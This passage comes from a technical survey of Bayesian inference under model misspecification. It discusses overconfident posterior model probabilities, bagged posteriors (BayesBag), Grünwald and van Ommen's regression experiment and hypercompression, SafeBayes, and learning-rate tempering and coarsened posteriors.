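The problem also arises outside biology. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues re-examined two prominent studies using the bootstrap. This technique draws observations at random, with replacement, from the original dataset to imitate the variation that new data would bring.

One study was Smets and Wouters's, whose model of the US economy is the usual starting point for models of this type at central banks. They had compared the basic version with eight variants, and although one variant got 99 per cent of the posterior probability, they carried on with the basic version. In 1,000 resampled datasets, a single model got more than 99 per cent only 35 per cent of the time, and five different models won at least once.

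The other study was about which of three brain regions receives the signal when people listen to speech. The published posterior probability for one region rounded to 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a non-negligible share of the new datasets conclusively supported a different region.

To find out what drives this instability, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor, which is the log posterior odds when the prior odds are even. For two linear regressions that assume the same known noise variance σ², when the true noise variance is σ*², it is

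(σ*²/σ²) × d²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² × k.

Here d² is the squared distance between the two models' best approximations to the true averages, summed over the data, and k measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The log odds therefore vary most when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they assume too little noise. The coin example shows the effect of d², because the log odds vary much more between 0.42 and 0.6, which are far apart, than between 0.4 and 0.42.

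The formula does not include how wrong the models are, but this matters indirectly, because models that are far from the truth can be farther from each other. This is a problem for the common practice of comparing a few very different models to cover the range of possibilities. The formula explains the economic case less well, since those variants differ from the basic version by only about one parameter. Oelrich and colleagues suggest that small differences can matter there because the model predicts seven quantities at once. Some combinations of these may vary much more than the model assumes, and disagreements about them have an outsized effect.

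Some statisticians doubt that a model's posterior probability is worth computing when every model is false. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post about the paper with the same title. The blogger agreed, but replied that people still have to make predictions with the flawed models they have, so they need some way to weight them.

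### Averaging over resampled datasets

If a slightly different dataset could change which model is favoured, one response is to average over such datasets. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) develops the theory of BayesBag, a method that does this. BayesBag draws M observations with replacement from the original N, computes the ordinary posterior as if these were the data, repeats this about 100 times, and averages the resulting posteriors.

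The coin shows why bagging helps. Suppose the surplus of heads is one standard deviation, as with 500,500 heads in a million tosses. In a resampled dataset of the same size, the surplus is the original one plus fresh random variation of about the same magnitude. Nearly every resample still gives a posterior close to 0 or 1, but only 84 per cent of them favour 0.6, so the bagged posterior is about 0.84, whereas the ordinary posterior is practically 1. Smaller resamples reduce the figure further, because the original surplus shrinks in proportion to the resample size M, while the random variation shrinks only in proportion to √M. At a quarter of the original size, the bagged posterior falls to 0.69.

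Huggins and Miller proved the general result for independent observations. For two equally wrong, distinct models, the ordinary posterior ends up at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bagged posterior with M = N is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which is still erratic but much less extreme. If M grows more slowly than N, though faster than √N, the bagged posterior converges to one half. (Coarsened posteriors, which lower the learning rate as data accumulate, also stop the coin's log odds from spreading without limit.)

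When one model really is better, bagging also makes near-certainty in that model less likely. In the comparison between 0.42 and 0.6 at 1,000 tosses, Huggins and Miller's formula implies that bagging with M = N would cut the worse model's chance of getting over 99 per cent of the probability from 14.8 per cent to about 0.15 per cent, but would also cut the better model's chance from about 59 per cent to about 5 per cent.

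The simulations used regressions in which two different pairs of variables predicted the outcome equally well. In large samples, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one pair or the other equally often, while the bagged posterior divided its weight more evenly between them, especially when the resamples were small. When the model class contained the true model, bagging with a resample size M close to the sample size N made little difference.

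Huggins and Miller's most informative test with real data used mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They computed posteriors under five models of sequence change and measured how much probability each pair of posteriors placed on the same leading trees. Between the simplest model and the three other DNA models, the ordinary posteriors overlapped by at most 0.2 per cent and the bagged ones by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. When they split the DNA into halves and analysed each with the simplest model, the overlap between halves was zero for ordinary posteriors and between 21 and 32 per cent for bagged ones. For two of the more complex models, however, bagging reduced the overlap from 99 per cent to between 79 and 89 per cent.

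The method requires computing about 100 posteriors instead of one, although they can be computed in parallel. The user also has to choose M. Huggins and Miller suggest N to the power 0.95 by default, which is about 6,700 of the 10,605 sites in the whale DNA. They suggest N to the power 0.75 if the misspecification is severe and data are plentiful. Their theory does not cover time series or other dependent data.

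A follow-up, *Variational bagging* (2025), concerns uncertainty about the parameters of a single model. Jewson explains that misspecification gives the ordinary posterior over these parameters the wrong width, so its 95 per cent intervals may not cover the best-fitting value 95 per cent of the time. With full-size resamples, the bagged posterior tends to be too wide.

Bagging helps when model selection is unstable, but it does not help when the best model in the class is miscalibrated. Forecaster B's lead over forecaster A grows with the data, so in a long series almost every resample would favour B too.

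### What real cases can show

Nobody knows the true tree for real species, and a given tree is either right or wrong, so there is no frequency against which to check a posterior probability of 99 per cent. But if two analyses assign probabilities near 100 per cent to incompatible trees, at least one analysis is badly wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

A disagreement between methods is weaker evidence. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, found that posteriors for groups of species reached 100 per cent when bootstrap support, the share of resampled datasets that produce the group, was only about 80 per cent. Either measure could be at fault, but simulations can settle such questions because the true tree is known. In *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, all five methods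 tested, including a fast bootstrap method, overstated their support. A widely used Bayesian program was the second worst.

*Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* reports that 84.9 per cent of 14,081 stretches of mouse DNA supported a single tree with a posterior of at least 0.9. To check whether the star-tree paradox could explain this, the study tested whether the internal branch could have zero length, which was plausible for only 247 stretches. This rules out the simplest form of the paradox for most of the genome, but not the form that Yang and Zhu consider most relevant, in which a wrong model of sequence change fits a non-zero branch to data from a star tree.

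A wrong model can also favour the same false tree in most simulations. Serra Silva and Telford (2026), in *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?*, studied five large animal groups, including molluscs, flatworms and segmented worms. Published studies have supported each of the 15 possible unrooted trees for these groups. They simulated data in which all five groups split at once, using two real datasets as the basis, and scored every possible rooted tree by maximum likelihood. With the correct model of sequence change, no tree had a significant advantage. With a simpler, wrong model, the same false tree came first in 84 per cent of the simulations based on one dataset, and a different false tree came first in 98 per cent of those based on the other.

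A Bayesian posterior also depends on the likelihood, so one computed with that simpler model would probably show the same bias. In these simulations, the simpler model favours one false tree over the others, by a margin that grows with the amount of data. Resampling the data would therefore mostly return the same tree, and a researcher who relied on bagging to expose the error would see a stable result.

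## Simulated regression with good log loss and poor predictions

Grünwald and van Ommen used simulated data to see whether ordinary linear regression can fail in the way Grünwald and Langford had proved for their artificial classifiers. The posterior had an excellent log loss, at first even better than that of the best member of the hypothesis class, but its predictions of the quantity of interest were very poor.

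### An experiment with half the data at zero

Linear regression predicts a quantity Y as a weighted sum of input variables, or covariates, plus random noise. The standard version assumes that the noise has the same variance whatever the values of the covariates. In the main experiment there are 50 covariates in a fixed order and 51 nested models. The smallest model uses no covariates, the next uses only the first, and so on up to all 50. Only four covariates matter:

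Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

The covariates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the control experiment, the noise always has variance 0.025, so the four-covariate model is correct.

In the misspecified version, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On tails, the point follows the formula above, but with noise variance 0.05. On heads, Y and all the covariates are exactly zero. The average noise variance is still 0.025, but the variance is no longer constant, so the class does not contain the true distribution. The zero points lie exactly on the true regression line, so one might expect them to make the line easier to find.

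The pseudo-true member of the class still has the true coefficients, with a noise variance of 0.025. It predicts Y with the smallest possible squared error, and its stated variance equals its average squared error. The wrong assumption of constant noise would therefore seem to matter little to someone who only wants to predict Y. The prior is favourable too, since its formula gives about 85 per cent of the weight to models with four covariates or fewer. A uniform prior over the models led to indistinguishable results.

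Grünwald and van Ommen ran each version 30 times and averaged the results. They tracked the expected squared error on new data and the number of covariates in the most probable model. They also divided the actual squared error by the error the posterior implied, so a ratio above 1 indicates overconfidence.

### What standard Bayes did

When the model was correct, standard Bayes did very well on all three measures. Raising the number of covariates to 100 made essentially no difference.

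In the misspecified version it did badly on all three. Grünwald and van Ommen report that until about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times that of the best member, or roughly 0.075 instead of 0.025. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.045. As data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more covariates, and it was overconfident about its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but with 100 covariates it needed far more data to do so.

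The failure can also occur without a choice between models. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried Bayesian ridge regression, which here uses a single model with all 50 covariates and a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* describes its average coefficients as "ridiculous" at sample sizes below 300. A common refinement, setting the strength of the pull by maximising the probability of the data, was the best method when the model was correct but failed when it was misspecified.

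Other standard model selection methods also had severe problems with the same data. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalise models for extra parameters, while cross-validation tests each model on data left out of the fitting. With all of these methods, the squared error rose before it fell. AIC and a variant called generalised cross-validation behaved much like standard Bayes but recovered less well. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the four-covariate model, but leave-one-out cross-validation still often chose a model that was too large.

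Another version of the experiment shows how much harm the zeros do. Its covariates are polynomials of a single input, up to degree 50, and the true curve is flat at zero. Standard Bayes fitted a wavy curve to 100 data points, about half of them zeros. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the zeros, leaving only the noisy points, standard Bayes did very well.

### How low log loss and high squared error can go together

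For any single member of the class with noise variance σ²,

expected log loss = squared error / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

At a given σ², a lower log loss therefore means a lower squared error. If a member had three times the squared error of the best one, its log loss would be higher by ½ log 3, or about 0.55, per data point, even with the most favourable choice of σ². Over 100 points, the difference adds up to about 55.

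The predictive mixture cannot fall that far behind. A result that goes back to the statistician Andrew Barron (1998) extends the guarantee on the mixture's total loss to continuous parameters. In this experiment, the mixture's expected total log loss exceeds the best member's by at most about (k/2) log n plus a constant, where n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the best member. That model has an intercept, four coefficients and a noise variance, so k is 6 and the bound at 100 points is about 14 plus the constant.

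If the mixture resembled some member of the class, its low log loss would imply a low squared error. Its squared error was high, so at many sample sizes it cannot have resembled any member.

The difference is in the variance. At the zeros every coefficient is multiplied by zero, so the members with substantial posterior weight all predict nearly the same value. Elsewhere their predictions differ, because the data have not yet determined the coefficients. Averaging their forecasts therefore gives a distribution that is narrow at the zeros and wide elsewhere. The true noise follows the same pattern, which no single member can match because each has the same variance everywhere.

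The table works through an example with round numbers, which are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. The mixture states a variance of 0.0025 at the zeros and 0.05 elsewhere. Its average prediction is right at the zeros but poor elsewhere, where its squared error is 0.15. (The log loss of a continuous quantity can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.)

| | Best member | Illustrative mixture |
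|---|---|---|
| Log loss at the zeros | −0.93 | −2.08 |
| Log loss elsewhere | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Squared error implied by its variances | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The mixture has the lower log loss despite three times the squared error, because it gains more at the zeros than it loses elsewhere. It is also badly overconfident, since its predicted variances imply an error of about 0.026.

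Only the larger models can do this at moderate sample sizes. After 50 data points, about 25 of them noisy, the data leave at least 25 combinations of coefficients undetermined in a model with 50 covariates. Under the experiment's prior, uncertainty about these combinations makes the variance away from the zeros at least 25 times larger than the noise variance. With four covariates, uncertainty about the coefficients adds only about a fifth of the noise variance.

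This also explains why the posterior moves to larger models. Bayes' rule weights each model by the probability it gave to all the data so far, averaged over its coefficients, which amounts to scoring the model's predictive mixture by its total log loss. A large model can therefore gain posterior weight because its members predict well when averaged together, even if each predicts badly on its own.

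### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the mixture's total log loss is lower than that of its best member. The name comes from reading log loss as code length. They demonstrated hypercompression in a single run, in which the mixture stayed ahead of the best member until about 100 data points. Most of its advantage came from the zeros.

The lead was far too large to be luck under a correct model. If a particular member had generated the data, the probability that the mixture gave to the data, divided by the probability that this member gave, would average 1. A non-negative quantity that averages 1 exceeds e^K with probability at most e^(−K), so a lead of more than K in total log loss has at most that probability. At about 90 data points the lead was more than 30, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion. A researcher with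 real data can't run this exact check, because the best member is unknown.

Grünwald and van Ommen also scored predictions from individual members drawn at random from the posterior. These predictions had a terrible log loss until about 100 data points, after which they did almost as well as the mixture. This is direct evidence that the mixture's good score came from averaging the members rather than from the members themselves.

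If the explanation is right, preventing the mixture from becoming too narrow at the zeros should help. Fixing the assumed noise variance does this, because the mixture's variance cannot be smaller than the variance its members share. When Grünwald and van Ommen averaged over models with a fixed variance well above 0.025, standard Bayes worked well. Lowering the learning rate with their SafeBayes method was also very effective on the same data.

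The explanation also accounts for the slow recovery. As noisy points accumulate, they determine the coefficients more closely, and the members' predictions converge. The mixture then loses its extra variance away from the zeros, and so loses its advantage over the best member. This takes longer with more covariates because there are more coefficients to determine.

### Benign and bad misspecification

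Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the model's members has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than the best single member does, and benign otherwise. Grünwald and Langford's main classification example is bad in this sense.

A convex class rules out bad misspecification. The predictive mixture is itself a member of the class, so its expected log loss cannot be lower than the best member's. Barron's bound limits how much higher it can be in total, so for most sample sizes the mixture must predict nearly as well as the best member. It cannot make up for poor predictions at some points with exceptionally good scores at others.

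The convexity condition applies to the probability distributions, so linear regression does not meet it, even though averaging two sets of coefficients gives another valid set. An average of two normal distributions with different means can have two peaks, while a normal distribution has only one. Making the class convex would require letting Y follow any mixture of normal distributions, with any number of components, at every value of the covariates, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider clearly impractical. Adding the mixtures can also make classification worse, as in Grünwald and Langford's example with three classifiers.

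Filling the gaps between members of a model class does not always prevent the failure. It works for a class of two biased coins because, for a single toss, a mixture of two coins is another coin, so adding every coin in between makes the class convex. High-dimensional regression already allows every value of its coefficients and still fails, because mixtures of its members lie outside the class.

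Grünwald and van Ommen also conclude from Barron's bound that, for independent observations, only two things can stop the posterior from concentrating around the best member. Either the prior puts too little weight near that member, or a mixture predicts at least as well as the best member although the mixture's components are much worse. When the mixture only matches the best member, they call this spurious compression, and it can happen even when the class contains the truth. The forecasts are then sound, but the posterior's uncertainty intervals for the parameters may be meaningless.

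Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes with the full mixture when only log loss matters, as in data compression. The harm comes when people take a low log loss as evidence that the posterior will do well at other tasks, such as predicting Y accurately or estimating the size of its own errors.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Grünwald and van Ommen put "inconsistency" in their title but have not proved it. With finitely many covariates the posterior eventually recovers, as their simulations show and a theorem by De Blasi and Walker implies. They claim that with infinitely many it never would. Their main evidence is that recovery takes longer with 100 covariates than with 50, and two values are weak evidence for a claim about infinity. One of the weakest known conditions that guarantee consistency also fails in the infinite case, but consistency could still hold without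 it. The poor results at finite sample sizes stand whether or not the claim is true.

A more practical objection is that the data are unrealistic. Grünwald and van Ommen themselves call the experiment "evilly chosen". Anyone who looked at the data would notice that half the points are identical, and would probably then choose a model in which the noise can vary.

Some of the variations in the 2014 version by Grünwald and van Ommen address this objection. The problem persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points had covariates and noise one fifth of the usual size instead of being exactly zero. Moving the easy points elsewhere on the true line did not change the results. With only a quarter of the points at zero, standard Bayes still performed somewhat poorly, but its errors were much smaller and it recovered sooner. When the true coefficients were ten times larger, it found the right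 model shortly after 50 points.

The choice of prior also matters, but none of the priors tested reliably fixed the problem. One that followed published advice by Raftery and colleagues worked well when half the points were zeros. When three quarters were zeros, the failure returned, with errors about 20 times as large as before. The g-prior, another popular choice, failed at every setting tested.

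Evidence from real data is limited and mixed. In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen knew of only one relevant test, in a master's thesis by Jansen that compared standard Bayes with a method resembling SafeBayes on several real data sets. Standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. But the other method had also done poorly in the simulated experiment, so this was a weak test of whether a good alternative would have helped.

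In a later thesis, de Heide found the problem in real data. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, standard Bayes overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London, and SafeBayes did substantially better. The noise in both data sets appears to vary. Both analyses fitted curves made of sine and cosine waves, which are flexible enough to overfit easily. They therefore show that the failure can occur in practice, but not that it is common.

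De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, asked whether priors that favour simple solutions would prevent this failure. The lasso prior, which favours small coefficients, had made standard Bayes work in a version of the original experiment. They changed the covariates to sine and cosine waves and kept half the points at zero. The true curve was flat, which is what the prior favours, but with 50 data points the posterior put most of its weight on curves with many non-zero coefficients. The mixture's variance was again small around the data points and large elsewhere. They also report two real data sets on which standard Bayes performed poorly with both the lasso and the horseshoe, another prior of this kind.

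## Tempering the posterior: theorems and simulations

Standard Bayes did badly in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment, while their SafeBayes method did well on the same data by learning more slowly. SafeBayes uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior never moves from the prior. For two hypotheses g and h, the log posterior odds become

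log prior odds of g over h + η × [L(h) − L(g)],

so at η = 1/2 each observation moves the log odds half as far as usual.

Statisticians temper the posterior to improve predictions, to calibrate their uncertainty about parameters so that 95 per cent intervals contain the best-fitting value 95 per cent of the time, or to keep the posterior from becoming nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis. These three aims are easy to confuse because they share a formula, but a value of η that achieves one can be useless for another.

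### Choosing η for better predictions

The best η for prediction depends on the unknown truth, so it has to come from the data. The SafeBayes algorithm of Grünwald and van Ommen finds it in four steps:

1. Fix a grid of candidate values. In the main experiment the grid ran from 1 down to 1/256, with each value about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each data point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
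3. Work out the log loss of every member of the class on the new point, average these losses using the posterior weights, and add the result to a running total.
4. Choose the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

The third step averages the members' losses, whereas standard Bayes uses the loss of their averaged forecast. Suppose two models of a fair coin give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and have equal weight. Their mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 per toss, but the members' average loss is 0.714. The members' average loss is never below the mixture's, and the two are close only when the members with substantial weight make similar forecasts. Hypercompression, in which a mixture scores well although its members predict badly, therefore does not improve a posterior's score in SafeBayes.

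Methods that score the mixture favour hypercompression, and they failed in the regression experiment. Empirical Bayes picks the η under which the mixture gave the data the highest probability. It tended to choose values close to 1, so it differed little from standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen found that leave-one-out cross-validation worked well for choosing η with squared error but "behaved terribly" with log loss.

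SafeBayes needed about twice as much data in the misspecified experiment as in the correctly specified one to reach the same accuracy. This is about the best one could expect, since half the misspecified points were zeros and carried very little information. SafeBayes quickly found the right four covariates, and raising the number of available covariates from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct.

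In the ridge version of the experiment, slower learning helps by pulling the coefficients more strongly towards zero. A learning rate of η has the same effect on the average coefficients as making the prior's pull 1/η times as strong. SafeBayes even beat standard Bayes here when the model was correct, because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. Some of its advantage can therefore come from correcting a poor prior.

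The gains on real data were smaller. De Heide and colleagues report a mean squared error of 6.04 for SafeBayes on the Seattle temperatures, compared with 6.16 for standard Bayes with the same lasso prior, an improvement of about 2 per cent. On the London pollution data the errors were 1,142 and 1,201, an improvement of about 5 per cent.

### What the theory of SafeBayes guarantees

Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the pseudo-true member if the prior puts enough weight near that member and the ratio between the probabilities that any two members give an outcome stays below a fixed limit. The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed as the data came in, rather than to the usual posterior. It does not cover the regression experiment, because the ratio between two normal distributions with different means grows without bound in the tails. Grünwald and van Ommen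 think it very likely that the limit is unnecessary, and suspect that the averaging is too. In their experiments, averaging made little difference to SafeBayes.

A related theorem explains why a small η should help. If one member of the class generated the data, the ratio of any other member's probability for an outcome to the true member's probability averages 1. When no member is true, the corresponding ratio to the best member can average more than 1, so bad members score well by chance too often. Raising the ratio to a small power can bring the average back down. The central condition holds at a power η̄ if, for every member, the ratio raised to that power averages at most 1. De Heide and colleagues quote a theorem by Grünwald and Mehta that if the condition holds at η̄, then with any learning rate below η̄ the posterior concentrates around the best member, at a speed that depends on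 how much prior weight lies near that member.

They proved that the condition holds at some positive power for a broad family of regression models, including logistic regression, even when the noise is badly misspecified. Their proof requires the class to contain the correct average outcome for each input, the outcomes to have light tails, and the parameters and inputs to be bounded. For a normal model with a fixed variance and normal data, the threshold is the assumed variance divided by the true one. When this ratio is above 1, the data should get more weight than standard Bayes gives them.

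This kind of theorem does not correct miscalibration, as forecasters A and B show. A always says 0.5, while B says 0.9 for outcomes that happen 75 per cent of the time. The ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.56 when B's favoured outcome occurs and 5 when it doesn't, so it averages 1.67. The central condition holds only up to a power of about 0.084. But B is the best member, so at a lower learning rate the theorem guarantees concentration on B, whose forecasts are miscalibrated. SafeBayes has the same limitation, because the smallest value on its grid is above zero and the posterior ends up on B at any fixed positive η.

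### Restoring the width of the posterior

A misspecified posterior can be centred in the right place and still have the wrong width. Suppose a model assumes that measurements have variance 1 when the true variance is 4. After n measurements, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√n across datasets. The 95 per cent interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67 per cent of the time. More data don't help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

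The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance

H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the average curvature of the log loss at the best-fitting value. The estimate itself varies between datasets with covariance

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n,

where J is the variance of the slope of the log loss for a single observation. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because two copies of H⁻¹ enclose J. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, explain the problem by comparing the two. If the model is correct, H equals J and the covariances agree. Otherwise the posterior takes its width from the curvature alone and ignores how much the data really vary. In the example with the wrong variance, H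 is 1 and J is 4.

Tempering multiplies the curvature H by η, which divides the posterior covariance by η, so η = 1/4 gives the intervals the right width in this example. In general, intervals for a single parameter have the right width when η equals H/J. For a normal model with a fixed variance, H/J is the assumed variance divided by the true variance, which is also the threshold in the central condition. However, concentration requires an η below this threshold, while correct coverage requires an η equal to it.

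The true variance is unknown in practice, so Syring and Martin proposed estimating coverage with the bootstrap. For a candidate η, their method resamples the data many times, computes a 95 per cent credible region from each resample, and counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95 per cent do, it lowers η to widen the regions, and if more do, it raises η. It repeats these steps until 95 per cent of the regions contain the estimate.

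Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested this bootstrap method against SafeBayes and two others. In the normal example, coverage under SafeBayes fell further below the 95 per cent target as the misspecification grew, while coverage under the bootstrap method stayed at the target. They also simulated regressions with four coefficients, in which the size of the noise depended on one covariate. All four methods did well when the noise varied mildly, but only the bootstrap method reached 95 per cent coverage when it varied a lot. SafeBayes was not designed for coverage, so these results do not count against it as a method of prediction. The bootstrap method has a good record in simulations but no formal proof.

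Tempering also can't correct a posterior centred on the wrong value, whatever the learning rate η. Wu and Martin used logistic regression to estimate how much patients must improve on a medical scale before they tend to feel better. When the assumed curve was badly wrong, all four methods of choosing η had poor coverage, because the model's best-fitting threshold differed from the true one and η affects a posterior's spread much more than its centre. The bootstrap can't reveal this error because it checks coverage of the best-fitting threshold.

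A single learning rate also cannot correct every parameter, as Jewson notes. Suppose a model estimates two separate means and assumes variance 1 for both, when the true variances are 4 and 1/4. The correct η is 1/4 for the first mean and 4 for the second. Choosing 1/4 makes the intervals for the second mean four times too wide. Frazier and colleagues avoid choosing a learning rate by replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic formula, built from its gradient and an estimate of the gradient's variance. In the normal example, the assumed variance cancels out of this formula, leaving the variance observed in the data. With enough data, their posterior has the sandwich covariance for all parameters at once.

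### Keeping the posterior from false certainty

A fixed learning rate only delays false certainty. With η = 1/2, the expected log odds for B over A after 200 cases are 3.85 instead of 7.7, but they still grow in proportion to the number of cases. A fixed η also doesn't change which forecaster is ahead when the prior odds are even, so A still leads in the same 28 per cent of runs. With the fair coin, halving the log odds roughly doubles the chance that the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 after 10,000 tosses, from 9 to 18 per cent, but that chance still shrinks to zero as the tosses continue.

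To stop this, the learning rate has to fall as data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derived a rate that does so from a different view of the data. They imagine ideal data that really did come from the model, and treat the observed data as a slightly corrupted version. Standard Bayes conditions on the ideal data being identical to the observed data. Their coarsened posterior conditions only on the two being close, meaning that the KL divergence between their observed frequencies is below some tolerance. Since nobody knows the right tolerance, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

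η = 1 / (1 + n/α).

The n observations then count as nη = 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations. This effective sample size is close to n while n is small and approaches α as n grows, so the posterior eventually stops concentrating. In the limit, each hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times exp(−α × its KL divergence from the truth).

B's KL divergence is lower than A's by 0.0385. With α = 50, the long-run odds for B over A are therefore exp(50 × 0.0385), or about 7 to 1. The table shows the odds at several sample sizes, converted from the average log odds.

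| Cases | Standard Bayes | η = 1/2 | Coarsened, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,200 to 1 | 47 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 10³³ to 1 | 10¹⁷ to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 10³³⁴ to 1 | 10¹⁶⁷ to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |

The forecasts improve as well. At odds of 7 to 1, the mixture forecasts about 0.85 where B forecasts 0.9 and the true frequency is 0.75. Its expected log loss is 0.595, compared with 0.655 for B and 0.562 for a forecaster who knows the frequencies. An α of about 13 would make the mixture exactly calibrated, but that is a coincidence of this example, and the method gives no reason to choose that value.

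With the fair coin, the coarsened posterior returns to one half. The surplus of heads or tails typically grows like √n, while η shrinks like 1/n, so their product tends to zero. After 500,500 heads in a million tosses, the standard posterior probability of the model with a 0.6 chance of heads is almost 1, while the coarsened posterior with α = 50 gives that model a probability of 0.505.

Miller and Dunson offer a rule for choosing α when the data are yes-or-no with a frequency near one half. If corruption might shift the frequency by about ε, α should be 1/(2ε²), so a tolerance of 0.02 gives α = 1,250. They tried this value in a test of the hypothesis that the frequency is exactly 0.5 against the alternative that it could be anything. When the data came from a frequency of 0.51, the standard posterior eventually rejected 0.5, but the coarsened posterior continued to favour it, with a limiting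 probability of about 0.96 by their formula. When the data came from 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior rejected 0.5 too. By the same rule, α = 50 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.1, which is the distance of the 0.4 and 0.6 models from a fair coin.

Coarsening also helped recover latent structure. Miller and Dunson drew data from two lopsided groups and fitted a model that assumes symmetrical, bell-shaped ones. As the data grew, the standard posterior favoured more and more groups to fit the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior continued to favour two.

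The drawback of coarsening is that it makes some real differences impossible to learn. If the data are clean, a coarsened posterior with α = 1,250 will never strongly favour a frequency of 0.51 over 0.5. It can still strongly favour a much better hypothesis. If the class also contained a corrected B that predicts 0.75, with equal prior weights and α = 50, the corrected B would end up with about 99 per cent of the posterior.

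### Why η often hardly affects predictions

The success of SafeBayes seems to conflict with a theorem in McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They proved that in large samples the choice of η has almost no effect on the predictive mixture, because for any η between two fixed positive limits, the mixture converges to the forecast of the single best-fitting member. For example, when estimating a normal mean with a known variance of 1 and a flat prior, the mixture is normal with variance 1 + 1/(ηn). At n = 100, this variance is 1.01 for η = 1 and 1.04 for η = 1/4, so the forecast standard deviations differ by about 1.5 per cent.

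The theorem covers misspecified models, whose best-fitting member is generally miscalibrated. The tempered mixture is then miscalibrated too, whatever the learning rate η. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot correct miscalibration caused by misspecification. They also warn that looking for the η that predicts best is an ill-defined problem in large samples, because a wide range of values predict almost equally well.

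Their main condition is that the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting member. The regression experiment did not meet it at the sample sizes where SafeBayes helped most. The data had not yet determined the coefficients, so a stronger pull towards the prior could change the forecast a great deal. Standard Bayes recovered once it had enough data, as the theorem suggests. Wu and Martin's regressions had only four coefficients and at least 100 observations, and the choice of η made little difference to the accuracy of the estimates.

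Coarsened posteriors fall outside the theorem for a different reason. McLatchie and colleagues extend their result to learning rates η that shrink with the sample size n, provided that nη still grows without limit. In a coarsened posterior, nη levels off at α, so the posterior never concentrates and A keeps its share of the weight.

Grünwald and Langford's classification example also lies outside the theorem, because its posterior never concentrates on the best classifier. A fixed learning rate does not always solve the problem there either. Zhu and Srebro's method multiplies a classifier's description length by a constant, which is equivalent to tempering with η equal to one over that constant, so in the worst case η has to shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

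### When the data choose η

Much of the theory treats η as fixed, but in practice it usually depends on the data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, proved results that hold however the data determine η. If η tends to zero more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still becomes approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, under regularity conditions. This can fail if η shrinks at the rate 1/n. The prior also shifts the posterior mean by an amount of order 1/(ηn), which is negligible relative to the estimate's sampling error, of order 1/√n, only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. These guarantees concern estimates of the best-fitting parameters, and a model with those parameters can still be miscalibrated.

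In their simulations, the true outcome depended on three covariates, but the fitted model left out the most important one, so the unexplained variance was 2 instead of the 1 the model assumed. As the sample grew, SafeBayes settled on a roughly constant η, while cross-validation using the mixture's log loss chose an η that shrank towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/n. This is probably because the mixture needs a wide posterior to make up for the missing variance, and the posterior stays wide only if η is that small. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the mixture's log loss had favoured an η close to 1. In both cases, choosing η by this score worked well for the mixture's forecasts but was a poor guide to the parameters.

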